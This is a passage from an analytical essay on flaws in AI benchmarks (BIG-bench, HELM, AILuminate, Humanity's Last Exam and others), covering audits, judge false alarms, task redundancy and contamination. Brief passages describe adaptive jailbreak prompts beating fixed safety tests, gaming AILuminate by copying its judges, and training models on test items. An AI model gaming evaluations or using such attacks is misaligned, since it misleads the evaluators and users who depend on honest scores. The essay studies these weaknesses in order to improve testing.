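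Voting works well against random slips. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is:

`3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028`

If three raters each mislabel 10% of responses, and their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three misread an unclear instruction in the same way, the vote does not correct the error. Ghosh and colleagues list clearer guidelines and more human judgements per response among the improvements needed. They also describe a separate project in which psychiatric experts at Stanford labelled responses about suicide and self-harm, because an average rater may miss what makes such a response dangerous.

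Some errors would pass even if raters applied the standard perfectly. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, raters looked for advice without a disclaimer and did not check whether the advice was true. A chatbot could therefore recommend the wrong treatment and pass, as long as it also told the user to consult a doctor.

The three-person vote applies only to the sampled responses that MLCommons used for training. In an ordinary test, the language models judge every response, and people check a small percentage of the results. Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by these models to be the largest source of error they have observed in the scores. They designed the system to avoid passing dangerous responses, so it fairly often marks harmless ones as dangerous.

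### Keeping the items out of training data

BIG-bench's tasks were public, so the task files carry a canary string, a long and unique sequence of characters. A company can keep BIG-bench out of its training data by discarding every document that contains the string. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on some of the files. The method depends on companies cooperating, and it fails if someone copies the questions elsewhere without the string.

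Humanity's Last Exam and AILuminate both keep some test items private. If a model does much better on the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public set, deliberately or not. MLCommons withholds more of AILuminate. It keeps the official prompts confidential, has spares to rotate in, and publishes only 1,200 practice prompts, a tenth of that set. It also conceals which language models judge the responses and how it combines their verdicts. A company that knew these details could build the same judges into its product, block every response they would flag, and get a perfect score even if some of its responses were still unsafe.

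An appendix to the AILuminate paper records which precautions the team adopted. MLCommons barred suppliers from licensing the same prompts to several customers, and avoided publicly available sources. It did not search the web for the finished prompts, so it could have missed copies that were already online. It also did not seek additional prompts through peer review or submissions from the wider community, which is how BIG-bench got its tasks.

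Keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from correcting them. FutureHouse could dispute answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the organisers had published them. If a similar share of AILuminate's official prompts were defective, users would have to rely on MLCommons to find out.

### What each procedure would catch

| Project | Main checks before release | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
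|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | Peer review, automatic checks, human raters | Confusing tasks, broken files | Isolated wrong answers in specialist tasks, items that models had already seen |
| HELM | Taxonomy, uniform prompts | Gaps in coverage, unequal test conditions | Wrong answers in existing datasets |
| AILuminate | Supplier selection, quotas, software analysis, spot checks, three raters | Weak suppliers, empty categories, widespread lack of realism | Faults in a single category, misreadings that raters share |
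| Humanity's Last Exam | Filter against models, two rounds of review, sampled audits | Easy, vague or off-topic questions | Wrong answers that take more than five minutes to detect |

All four projects checked the general character of their tests better than they checked individual answers or verdicts. Team size doesn't fully explain this, since HELM's fairly small team could inherit wrong answers without writing any bad questions itself. In the projects with open calls, though, the breadth of subjects makes the problem worse. Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 contributors for more than 100 subjects, or fewer than ten per subject on average, and a specialist in one area of ecology may be unable to check questions in another. It also deliberately included some questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers often can't verify from published work. For these questions,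 the contributor may be the only person in the project who knows enough to notice a wrong answer.

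## Audits: how many items were wrong or easy to exploit

Since 2025, outside researchers and companies have checked parts of BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam item by item. They found wrong stored answers and unclear questions, which can deny a model marks it deserves. They also found items that a model can guess or solve with a trick, which inflate scores.

### Guessing and shortcuts in BIG-Bench Hard

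Before writing replacements for the 23 tasks in BBH, Kazemi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their design. Besides the 8 tasks with two possible answers, they found another 5 with at most five. A model that picks at random gets half marks on the first group and at least a fifth on the second. Even if it scored nothing on the other ten tasks, its average would be at least:

`(8 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2) / 23 = 0.217`

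So the guessing floor is about 22%, and higher if random guesses sometimes succeed on the other ten tasks. Guessing also makes partial ability look greater than it is. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right each time:

`score = k + (1 − k) × g`

On a two-option task, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 75% on average. BBH's guessing floor (g) is 0.217, so an average of 50% would mean that the model knows only about 36% of the answers. Readers can make this correction themselves, so I would call the guessing floor more a nuisance than a serious defect.

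Shortcuts are a worse problem, because no formula removes them. In BBH's geometric shapes task, the model reads a list of drawing commands and names the resulting shape. The command L draws a straight line, and Kazemi and colleagues noticed that the answer is a triangle whenever there are three L commands. A model can therefore get these items right just by counting the L commands. This is only one example, so it's weak evidence about how common shortcuts are in the other 22 tasks. BBH's items are also short, averaging 700 characters across tasks, and typically take only a few steps of reasoning.

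BIG-bench's open call was not the only cause of these problems. A smaller group chose the BBH tasks from the larger collection, and tasks with few possible answers are particularly easy to score automatically. Kazemi and colleagues, a team of 20 at Google, also ran into a shortcut when they tried to make BBH's true-or-false expressions harder by making them much longer. Their reference model kept solving the expressions, however many clauses they added. They read its working and found that it was putting the whole expression into a line of Python code and evaluating that. They then rewrote the task so that each expression included statements whose truth the model had to work out.

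### Computer-generated and handwritten items

The best evidence on wrong answers and bad wording in BIG-bench comes from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at MIT. The paper uses items from 15 older benchmarks, including 200 from each of three BIG-bench tasks, which involve counting objects, working out an order from clues and following directions.

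They gave every item to several leading models, then read each one that at least one model had got wrong. If the question was sound but the stored answer was wrong, they corrected the answer. If the question was ambiguous, contradictory or broken, they removed it. Some of their results, combined by type of test, were:

| Tests | Items checked | Badly written items removed | Stored answers corrected |
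|---|---|---|---|
| Three BIG-bench logic tasks | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| SVAMP and GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 600 | 53 | 4 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP (reading comprehension) | 750 | 193 | 16 |

BIG-bench had only nine bad items, all from one task. That task had an error rate of 4.5%, and the other two had error rates of zero. Vendrow and colleagues attribute the low rates to the use of computer programs to generate the logic items. A program that puts three vehicles in order of age, then prints clues based on that order, will store the right answer unless it has a bug.

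Items written by hand contain more mistakes, even when the material is easy. Three authors wrote SVAMP, and about a tenth of its sampled items had to be removed or corrected. One question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the stored answer is 2. Reading comprehension items had the highest rate of problems, largely because many of the questions were open-ended enough to allow several reasonable answers.

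The counts are lower bounds. Nobody read an item if every model gave the stored answer, so the method misses any error that all the models share with the item's writer. More importantly, three computer-generated tasks out of BIG-bench's 204 are a poor guide to error rates in tasks that depend on a contributor's knowledge of mythology or a rare language. The low error rate shows that an open call can produce clean items, but only for tasks where correct answers are easy to produce.

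These figures also matter for HELM, which uses both GSM8K and MMLU. Vendrow and colleagues checked 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU and removed only 2, so the error rate probably varies a lot between HELM's datasets.

Auditors make mistakes too. Another team had already rechecked 100 of the same MMLU questions, and the two sets of corrections agreed on 99. In the remaining case, Vendrow and colleagues found that the other team's expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

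### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

Expert questions are much harder to audit, because a mistake may be visible only to someone who knows the literature. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using one of its agents and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question.

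FutureHouse's more exact figure of 29% comes to about 93 questions, less than 4% of the whole exam. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, biology, medicine and chemistry together make up about 18% of the questions, and mathematics about 41%. Applying the 29% to mathematics would be a mistake, because a reviewer can often derive a mathematical answer instead of looking for it in papers.

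FutureHouse's findings also call for caution because it had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors. An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't necessarily wrong, since papers contradict one another and the exam's organisers accepted questions based on unpublished research. But the organisers wanted answers that experts in the field would accept as unambiguous, so a question that fails this test is a bad exam question even if its author later proves right.

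In response, the organisers reviewed this part of the exam themselves and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, which they considered closer to FutureHouse's approach. So much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from the counting rule.

A simple calculation shows how much such a rule can matter. Take three reviewers who make independent mistakes 10% of the time, like the raters in the AILuminate example, and give them a perfectly good question. The chance of at least one objection is:

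`1 − 0.9³ = 0.271`

Reviewers will dispute 27% of good questions if one objection is enough to count a question as disputed, but only 2.8% if two are required. The second rule isn't necessarily better, though, because on a very specialised question the lone objector may be the only reviewer who knows the subject.

Even the organisers' lower figure is high for a test that developers use to compare models. At that rate, a perfect model would score at most 82%, or somewhat higher if some of the disputed answers are right.

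These problems also remained after a public search for errors. The search ended on 21 March 2025 and the final set of 2,500 questions followed on 3 April, according to the wiki page at systems-analysis.ru. FutureHouse published its audit in July. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

### The corrected edition of 2026

In February 2026, a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, published a corrected edition of the whole exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted the 2,500 questions into three groups:

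| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% figure covers defects in the worked explanations as well as in the questions and answers, so it doesn't mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. Each question came with an explanation, and 10 of the team's 19 categories of defect concern it. A faulty explanation may be a warning sign, but it doesn't change a model's score if the question and final answer are sound.

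The uncertain group also contains questions that may be good. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can more easily agree on what is correct. They handled other subjects conservatively. They also set questions aside when experts couldn't agree or the team lacked the necessary knowledge.

The audit was much more thorough than the original review. Outside experts first judged the question, answer and explanation separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and internal experts accepted it only if they saw no problem with the question or the answer. If a question seemed repairable, two independent expert teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose one or combined them. The corrections had to preserve what the question was meant to test.

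The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many errors mattered. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected edition. On items whose original question or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those items produced the whole overall gain, their share of the exam would be somewhere between:

`7 / 40 = 0.18` and `10 / 30 = 0.33`

This range is my rough estimate, and the true share could fall outside it, depending on how one treats the uncertain questions. Still, the range fits fairly well with the organisers' and FutureHouse's figures, and is far below 73%.

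Using models to help find errors can make an audit circular. If a team looks hardest at questions where models disagree with the stored answer, and sometimes changes the answer to match the models, scores will rise even if some of the changes are wrong. Zhai and colleagues tried to limit this problem by treating model outputs as supporting evidence and leaving the decisions to experts. Alibaba also has a commercial interest in how models perform on the exam. I trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

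The corrections also affect what the exam shows about overconfidence. Phan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer, and found that they were often very confident in answers the exam marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or stored answer, so models may have been right in some of the cases that looked like overconfidence. But this can't explain most of them. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the original exam, so even if a third of the questions were faulty and it deserved a mark for each, it would still have been wrong on most of the exam.

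### AILuminate's false alarms

In AILuminate, the errors to look for are wrong verdicts by the language models that act as judges. MLCommons can adjust how these models handle doubtful cases. Ghosh and colleagues describe a method based on entropy, a measure of how undecided a judge is. If a judge gives a response a probability p of being safe, the entropy of its verdict is:

`H = −[p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)]`

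A verdict to which a judge assigns 99% probability has an entropy of about 0.06, while one at 60% has an entropy of about 0.67. MLCommons can make a judge stricter by setting an entropy threshold and, for example, counting any "safe" verdict above it as "unsafe".

MLCommons chose caution because most of the systems it tests have had safety training and rarely give dangerous responses, so it didn't want to miss the few they do. But when nearly all responses are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them. If 1% of a chatbot's responses to the 12,000 official prompts were unsafe, and the judges caught 95% of these but also flagged 3% of the harmless responses, they would flag 114 unsafe responses and about 356 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 3.9% instead of 1%, and about three quarters of the flagged responses would be harmless.

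Most of AILuminate's grades depend on how a system's measured rate compares with that of a reference system, which MLCommons builds from two small, openly available models. The same judges assess both, so if the reference is also truly unsafe 1% of the time, its measured rate will also be 3.9%, giving the correct ratio of 1. Ghosh and colleagues therefore argue that the shared bias does much less damage to the grades than to the raw scores.

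However, the offset is only partial. A constant rate of false alarms makes different systems look more alike:

| True rate of unsafe responses | Measured rate | True ratio to reference | Measured ratio | Grade from true ratio | Grade from measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.2% | 0.2 | 0.81 | Very Good | Good |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1 | 1 | Good | Good |
| 3% | 5.8% | 3 | 1.47 | Poor | Good |

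The error rates in this example are invented, and a lower false-alarm rate would narrow the gaps between grades less. The judges may also misjudge some systems more often than others, perhaps because of how those systems phrase their refusals. The errors then wouldn't cancel out, even between equally safe systems. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's error band can span several grades, so a buyer should be careful about preferring a "Very Good" chatbot to a "Good" one on this evidence alone.

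The top grade lacks even this partial protection. To be rated "Excellent", a system must have no more than 0.1% of its responses flagged, or 12 out of 12,000, regardless of the reference scores. A perfectly safe system would therefore miss the grade if just over 0.1% of its responses were wrongly flagged.

The grades for individual hazards have another weakness, because AILuminate assigns each unsafe response to the category of its prompt. If a prompt about defamation draws out advice on committing fraud but nothing defamatory, the response still counts against the system's defamation grade.

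Fixed prompts can also make a system look safer than it would be against a determined attacker. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that kept adjusting its prompts in response to a model's behaviour. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system were often much less effective on another, so a fixed list of attacks may happen to favour some systems' defences over others'. AILuminate doesn't claim to test resistance to expert attackers, but a reader who sees only the grade could easily miss that.

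### Two benchmarks from smaller teams

If large collaborations were the main cause of bad items, benchmarks from smaller teams should be noticeably cleaner. Two prominent cases suggest otherwise.

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The paper that introduced it has just over 20 authors, but other mathematicians also contributed problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. That percentage is higher than every estimate above for Humanity's Last Exam except the misleading 73%. The two benchmarks' errors may differ in seriousness, so I wouldn't conclude that FrontierMath was the worse test.

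The other case is SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix faults in real software and test programs check the fixes. It's a subset of SWE-bench, whose original paper has seven authors. OpenAI released the subset in 2024 after having software developers screen the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

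The 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately looked at the problems where errors were most likely. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the set, so the set has 500 problems in all, and the known share with flawed tests is at least:

`0.594 × 138 / 500 = 0.16`

That is close to the organisers' estimates for Humanity's Last Exam. In experiments with ImageNet, Guo found that errors were similarly concentrated among the items that models fail.

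### Team size or difficulty?

The audits fit difficulty better than team size as an explanation for errors:

| Benchmark | How it was built | How people or programs set the answers | Estimated share of faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three BIG-bench logic tasks | Open call, about 450 authors | Programs computed them | At least 1.5% |
| SVAMP | Three authors | People wrote simple arithmetic problems | About 10% |
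| Humanity's Last Exam | Open call, nearly 1,000 contributors | Experts answered their own questions | About 15% overall; 18–29% in chemistry and biology |
| SWE-bench Verified | Seven authors for the original set, later screening | Test programs judged software fixes | At least 16% |
| FrontierMath | Just over 20 authors, plus outside mathematicians | Experts solved research-level problems | 42% |

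BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam both used open calls, yet their audited items have very different error rates. The small-team benchmarks differ just as widely. Error rates are lowest where a program computed the answers and much higher where checking an answer takes an expert or complicated software. These are only five cases, and each auditor defined a faulty item differently, so their order is only approximate.

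It's harder to separate the effects of difficulty and review time. Hard questions take longer to check, and the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had only a few minutes for each. Alibaba's more careful procedure found many problems they had missed, which suggests that extra time would have helped. But it also left 689 questions unresolved, so some of the difficulty would remain even with much more review time. A fairer test would give a random half of an exam's new questions an hour of expert review each, then have the same auditors check both halves.

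Team size could still matter indirectly, because an open call can bring in tasks on more subjects than the reviewers know well. Research on large teams led to the prediction that error rates would be at least twice as high in the worst subjects or task types as in the best. BIG-bench fits this prediction in a narrow sense, since one of the three audited tasks had nine bad items and the other two had none.

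Humanity's Last Exam offers weaker support. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of its questions. If the organisers' figure of 18% applies to those questions and 15.4% applies to the whole exam, then the rate for all other subjects is about 14.8%, and the ratio between the two groups is only 1.2. The other subjects range from mathematics to the humanities, so their individual rates could differ much more. Using FutureHouse's 29% instead would give a ratio of about two, but the two rates would then come from different methods.

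## Reanalysis and experiments: what the large task collections measured

A benchmark can waste effort even if all its stored answers are correct. A new task adds little information if models' scores on it can be predicted from their other scores. BIG-bench has 204 tasks and HELM has 42 scenarios, so several groups of researchers have reanalyzed the published scores to find out how much of this testing was necessary.

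### Tasks that repeat one another

In this invented example, four models take five tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Logic puzzles | 90% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Film quiz | 70% | 65% | 35% | 25% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 85% | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Questions in a rare language | 30% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The first four tasks rank the models in the same order, so a researcher who only wants a ranking could run the arithmetic task and skip the other three. Model C is the best at the fifth task, which tests a rare language. The averages over all five tasks are 71%, 58%, 48% and 26%, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but the language task may be the only one that matters to speakers of that language.

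Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, looked for this kind of repetition in 56,143 BIG-bench results from six families of models. Each result recorded the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. They trained a small neural network on most of the results and had it predict the rest. They measured its success with R², which compares the predictions with a lazy guesser who always gives the average score:

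`R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)`

The baseline guess scores 0 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The network scored above 0.95, with a typical error under 5 percentage points.

This test was fairly easy because a network that has seen a model's scores with one and three worked examples can readily estimate its score with two. The network can also raise its R² by learning that some tasks are easy for every model. When Ye and colleagues hid all the results of certain model families on certain tasks, R² fell to 0.86. This harder test is closer to what a developer faces after running a new model on some tasks and wanting to predict its scores on the others.

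They also searched for small sets of tasks that would best predict a new model family's remaining scores. Their best set of eight matched BBH, which has 24 tasks by their count, and so did ordinary random sets of 16. Matching BBH is a low bar, because its builders chose its tasks for difficulty and it predicted worse than random sets of the same size. The more useful finding is that variety helped. Taking one task from each group of similar tasks worked about as well as picking the best of 5,000 random sets.

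### Cutting questions or cutting tasks

A full HELM run could cost more than $10,000 for a single model, so researchers have good reason to look for savings. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) took the scores of 37 models on the roughly 65,000 items in HELM's 16 core scenarios and recalculated the ranking from random samples of those items. The ranking barely changed when they used a tenth of the items in each scenario, and the models still fell into the same small groups when they used one item in 400.

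Simple statistics explains most of this. If a model gets 70% of a scenario's items right, the typical sampling error with 100 items is:

`√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046`

The error is 4.6 percentage points for one scenario. Averaging over 16 scenarios reduces it to about 1.1 points if the errors are independent. Testing 1,000 items per scenario would reduce it further, to about 0.4 points, at ten times the cost.

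Leaving out whole scenarios affected the rankings far more. Perlitz and colleagues drew 1,000 random selections of scenarios and found that a different but equally reasonable selection would quite likely have produced a different ranking and a different winner. They therefore advise against dropping datasets to save money, as they say BIG-bench Lite does. The evidence from HELM supports a benchmark with many kinds of task and few items in each. An open call suits this design, provided the contributors don't all submit the same kind of task.

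This is compatible with the finding that eight BIG-bench tasks can replace 24, because the studies used different methods. Ye and colleagues searched for informative tasks and used a trained network to fill in the missing scores, whereas Perlitz and colleagues dropped scenarios at random and ranked the models on the rest. HELM also started with only 16 core scenarios.

Perlitz and colleagues used their findings to design Flash-HELM, a procedure that tests a new model on 20 items, then 50, 200 and 1,000, and stops as soon as the model is clearly too weak for the higher ranks. On seven models they had not used in the analysis, it came close to the full ranking with up to 200 times less computation. HELM's software later included it.

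Even with every item included, models ranked next to each other often swapped places, and Perlitz and colleagues thought it pointless to discuss which model was at the top. This was partly because of HELM's summary score, the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged across scenarios. Suppose B beats A on two of three scenarios, so B's win rate is 67% and A's is 33%. The company behind A then enters two smaller versions that score just below A on everything. A's win rate rises to 78% because it always beats them, while B's stays at 67%. A now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Perlitz and colleagues found a real case in which removing a weaker model made the top two swap places.

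Careful selection of items can save even more than random sampling. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, borrowed item response theory from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly depends on the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty β:

`P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))`

On an item of difficulty 1, a model of ability 2 has a 73% chance of success and a model of ability 0 has a 27% chance. The version in *tinyBenchmarks* lets items depend on several abilities to different degrees. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated these numbers from earlier models' answers, grouped similar items together, and picked a representative from each group. With 100 items per scenario, their estimates of a model's full score were off by about 2 percentage points on average. This reduced MMLU from about 14,000 items to 100, and HELM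 Lite, a smaller edition of HELM with ten scenarios, from about 10,000 to 1,000.

An error of 2 points is small for a rough comparison but too large to separate two models with similar scores. The method also relies on new models resembling old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions and answers hard ones. They tried 40 models specialised in fields such as biology and finance. The estimates became only slightly worse when they selected items by item response theory, but noticeably worse when they used a simpler method based on which items earlier models had got right.

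These studies used models that are now old. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports a similar analysis of public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. Scores on five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five without the exam had a median error of 4.55 points, so the exam is useful for this purpose but not essential. Only 23.3% of the possible scores were available, and many came from the companies that built the models.

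### One ability or several

Factor analysis is a way of asking how many separate abilities lie behind a set of scores. It starts from correlations. If models that do well on one task also do well on all the others, a single number for each model can account for most of the pattern. That number is the model's score on a factor. In the simplest case:

`task score = loading × factor + remainder`

A task's loading measures how strongly scores on it depend on the factor. If the scores and the factor are standardized and the loading is 0.8, the factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in models' scores on that task. The rest comes from random error and whatever only that task measures.

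Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking things up in a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, had a correlation of 0.93, so running both added little information. At the other extreme, questions about sport and puzzles about liars had a correlation of only 0.11. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared.

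Kearns also summarises two earlier studies, one by Burnell and colleagues and one by Ilić and Gignac. They found the same general pattern with different tests:

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | 0.56 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.73 | One general factor, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading |
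| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 BBH tasks | 0.64 | One dominant factor, with 72% of shared variation |

The correlations are lowest for HELM, whose team deliberately chose varied scenarios. This is consistent with variety adding information, but it is weak evidence because the three studies used different models and Kearns calculated the correlations differently. Burnell and colleagues' three factors also fitted their data poorly by the usual standards, because their study had only 29 models.

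Reports also differ on how much of the variation the general factor explains. Kearns writes that it accounted for 65.6% in Ilić and Gignac's study, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85% for the same study. The lower figure agrees with the average loading of 0.81 that Kearns reports, since 0.81² is 0.656.

Kearns thinks this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size rather than a sign of general intelligence, because larger models tend to do better at everything. After adding model size to the analysis and rescaling the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, Kearns found three sizeable factors instead of one dominant one. They accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

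But the rescaling seems to account for most of this result. When Kearns fitted a version with rescaled scores but no information about size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Size accounted for only 47% of the differences between models on the original dominant factor, and the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. Kearns's preferred model predicted scores on unseen tasks with a smaller average error than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the 4,395 models are also closely related, since the leaderboard they came from covers just 64 basic designs.

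Whatever the factor is, the results don't support treating BBH's 19 tasks as measures of 19 separate abilities. They also don't show that the tasks measure only one, because a factor analysis groups any skill that appears in a single task with that task's random errors. In the invented table above, it would treat most of model C's skill in the rare language as noise.

### Sudden jumps

BIG-bench's organisers hoped to predict what larger models could do, but results on some tasks seemed to show that this was impossible. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. On one BIG-bench arithmetic task, according to Kearns, accuracy was low for models trained with fewer than about 10²² calculations and rose quickly above that. If abilities appear without warning, a developer can't rule out that the next model will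 have a dangerous one.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. Exact-match scoring, which gives a mark only if the whole answer is right, is the clearest case. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is p¹⁰:

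| Chance of getting each token right | Score with marks for each token | Score under exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but its exact-match score barely rises at first and makes nearly all its gains at the end. A small test exaggerates this pattern. A model with 60% accuracy per token has about a 55% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so its early progress may not show up at all.

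Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect. The leaderboard Kearns used takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the right option's probability rises from 10% to 40% but a wrong option has 45%, the score doesn't change. If the right option then rises a little further and overtakes the wrong one, the answer is scored as correct.

However, the jump is real for users even if the model improved gradually, because a sum with nine of ten digits right is wrong. The table undermines the claim that something new suddenly appears in the model, but developers should still worry about abilities that become usable over a short range of model sizes.

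The BIG-bench records also help test whether jumps in performance can be predicted. Ye and colleagues' network predicted performance almost as well on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent (R² = 0.94) as on the rest (R² = 0.95). Modified arithmetic, a well-known example of a jump, was among the five most predictable tasks.

That doesn't mean people could have predicted the jumps in advance, because the network's training data usually included similar models, or the same model with a different number of worked examples, making the same jump. Ye and colleagues think that predicting a jump from a description of the task alone would still be hard, and in a stricter test their network sometimes predicted jumps that never happened. Kearns describes a stronger result by Ruan and colleagues, who used the scores of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do, including on some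 of the supposedly emergent tasks. This suggests that researchers who look at a broad set of scores can predict at least some jumps.

BIG-bench's organisation made the dispute more likely. Contributors designed whole tasks, so each chose separately between partial credit and all-or-nothing marking, with no particular reason to consider how scores would look when plotted against model size. Two tasks could therefore show quite different curves because their contributors preferred different metrics. A central rule requiring every task to report both a strict and a gradual score, where possible, would have taken little effort and let readers see the effect of the metric at once.

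Benchmarks built without open calls can have this problem too. Perlitz and colleagues point out that teams who build a benchmark from existing datasets often keep those datasets' metrics, and HELM is an example. In both cases, nobody chose the metrics with the whole collection in mind.

### Training on the test

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* that having many tasks does little to protect a benchmark against cheating when the test items are public. They trained old, very small language models, the largest with 220 million parameters, directly on HELM Lite's test questions and answers.

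In one version of the experiment, a model trained on a single scenario and then took all ten. In the other, it trained on nine scenarios and took the tenth without having seen it. These are some of the second version's results for a model with 69 million parameters, next to the best scores on the official leaderboard in May 2025:

| Scenario | Best official score | Small model trained on the test |
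|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science), left out of training | 97.2% | 0.0% |

OpenBookQA's questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. To score zero, the small model must have failed to give usable answers, which means it had memorised responses without even learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

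Hasan and colleagues deliberately built the worst case, and anyone who tried to use such a model would notice the fraud within minutes. A capable model that had seen a tenth of the items would be much harder to catch, because its score would rise by a few points and it would still do well on everything else. The experiment shows that cheating on an open benchmark is easy, but it doesn't measure how often developers cheat or how much accidental exposure inflates the scores of released models.

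The obvious remedy for memorised answers is to keep some test items private, as Humanity's Last Exam and AILuminate do. Tasks that seem redundant for ranking models can also help, because a model's results on other tests predict its score on them. If results on a dozen tests predict 60% on a thirteenth and the model scores 90%, the gap should be investigated, since the model may be unusually good at that task or may have memorised the answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention possible exposure to the test data among the things that running a predictable benchmark can still reveal.

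### Safety scores and general ability

A separate safety benchmark adds little to tests of general ability if its scores simply rise with that ability. A company can then present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety.

The earlier factor analyses offer weak evidence that this happens with some tests. BBQ, one of HELM's scenarios, asks questions designed to reveal social bias. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, as Kearns describes it, BBQ belonged to the factor they named reasoning, along with the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. Many BBQ questions don't give enough information to say who did what, so a model that reasons better may score higher without being less prejudiced in other settings. Kearns also reports that accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models can recognise falsehoods, jumped once models became large enough.

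This is weak evidence about AILuminate. Burnell and colleagues studied only 29 models, and Kearns notes that BBH contains nothing on safety. There is also reason to expect a looser connection, because a company can improve its AILuminate grade by adding a stricter filter without improving its model's mathematics. But half of the prompts come with a misleading excuse, and a more capable model may be better at seeing through it.

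MLCommons could easily publish the correlation between systems' rates of unsafe responses and their scores on a few ability tests. If the correlation were high, a good AILuminate grade would be weaker evidence that a company had done any particular work on safety. The benchmark would still be useful, because more capable systems might really be safer and buyers would still want to know about the exceptions.

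### The case for breadth

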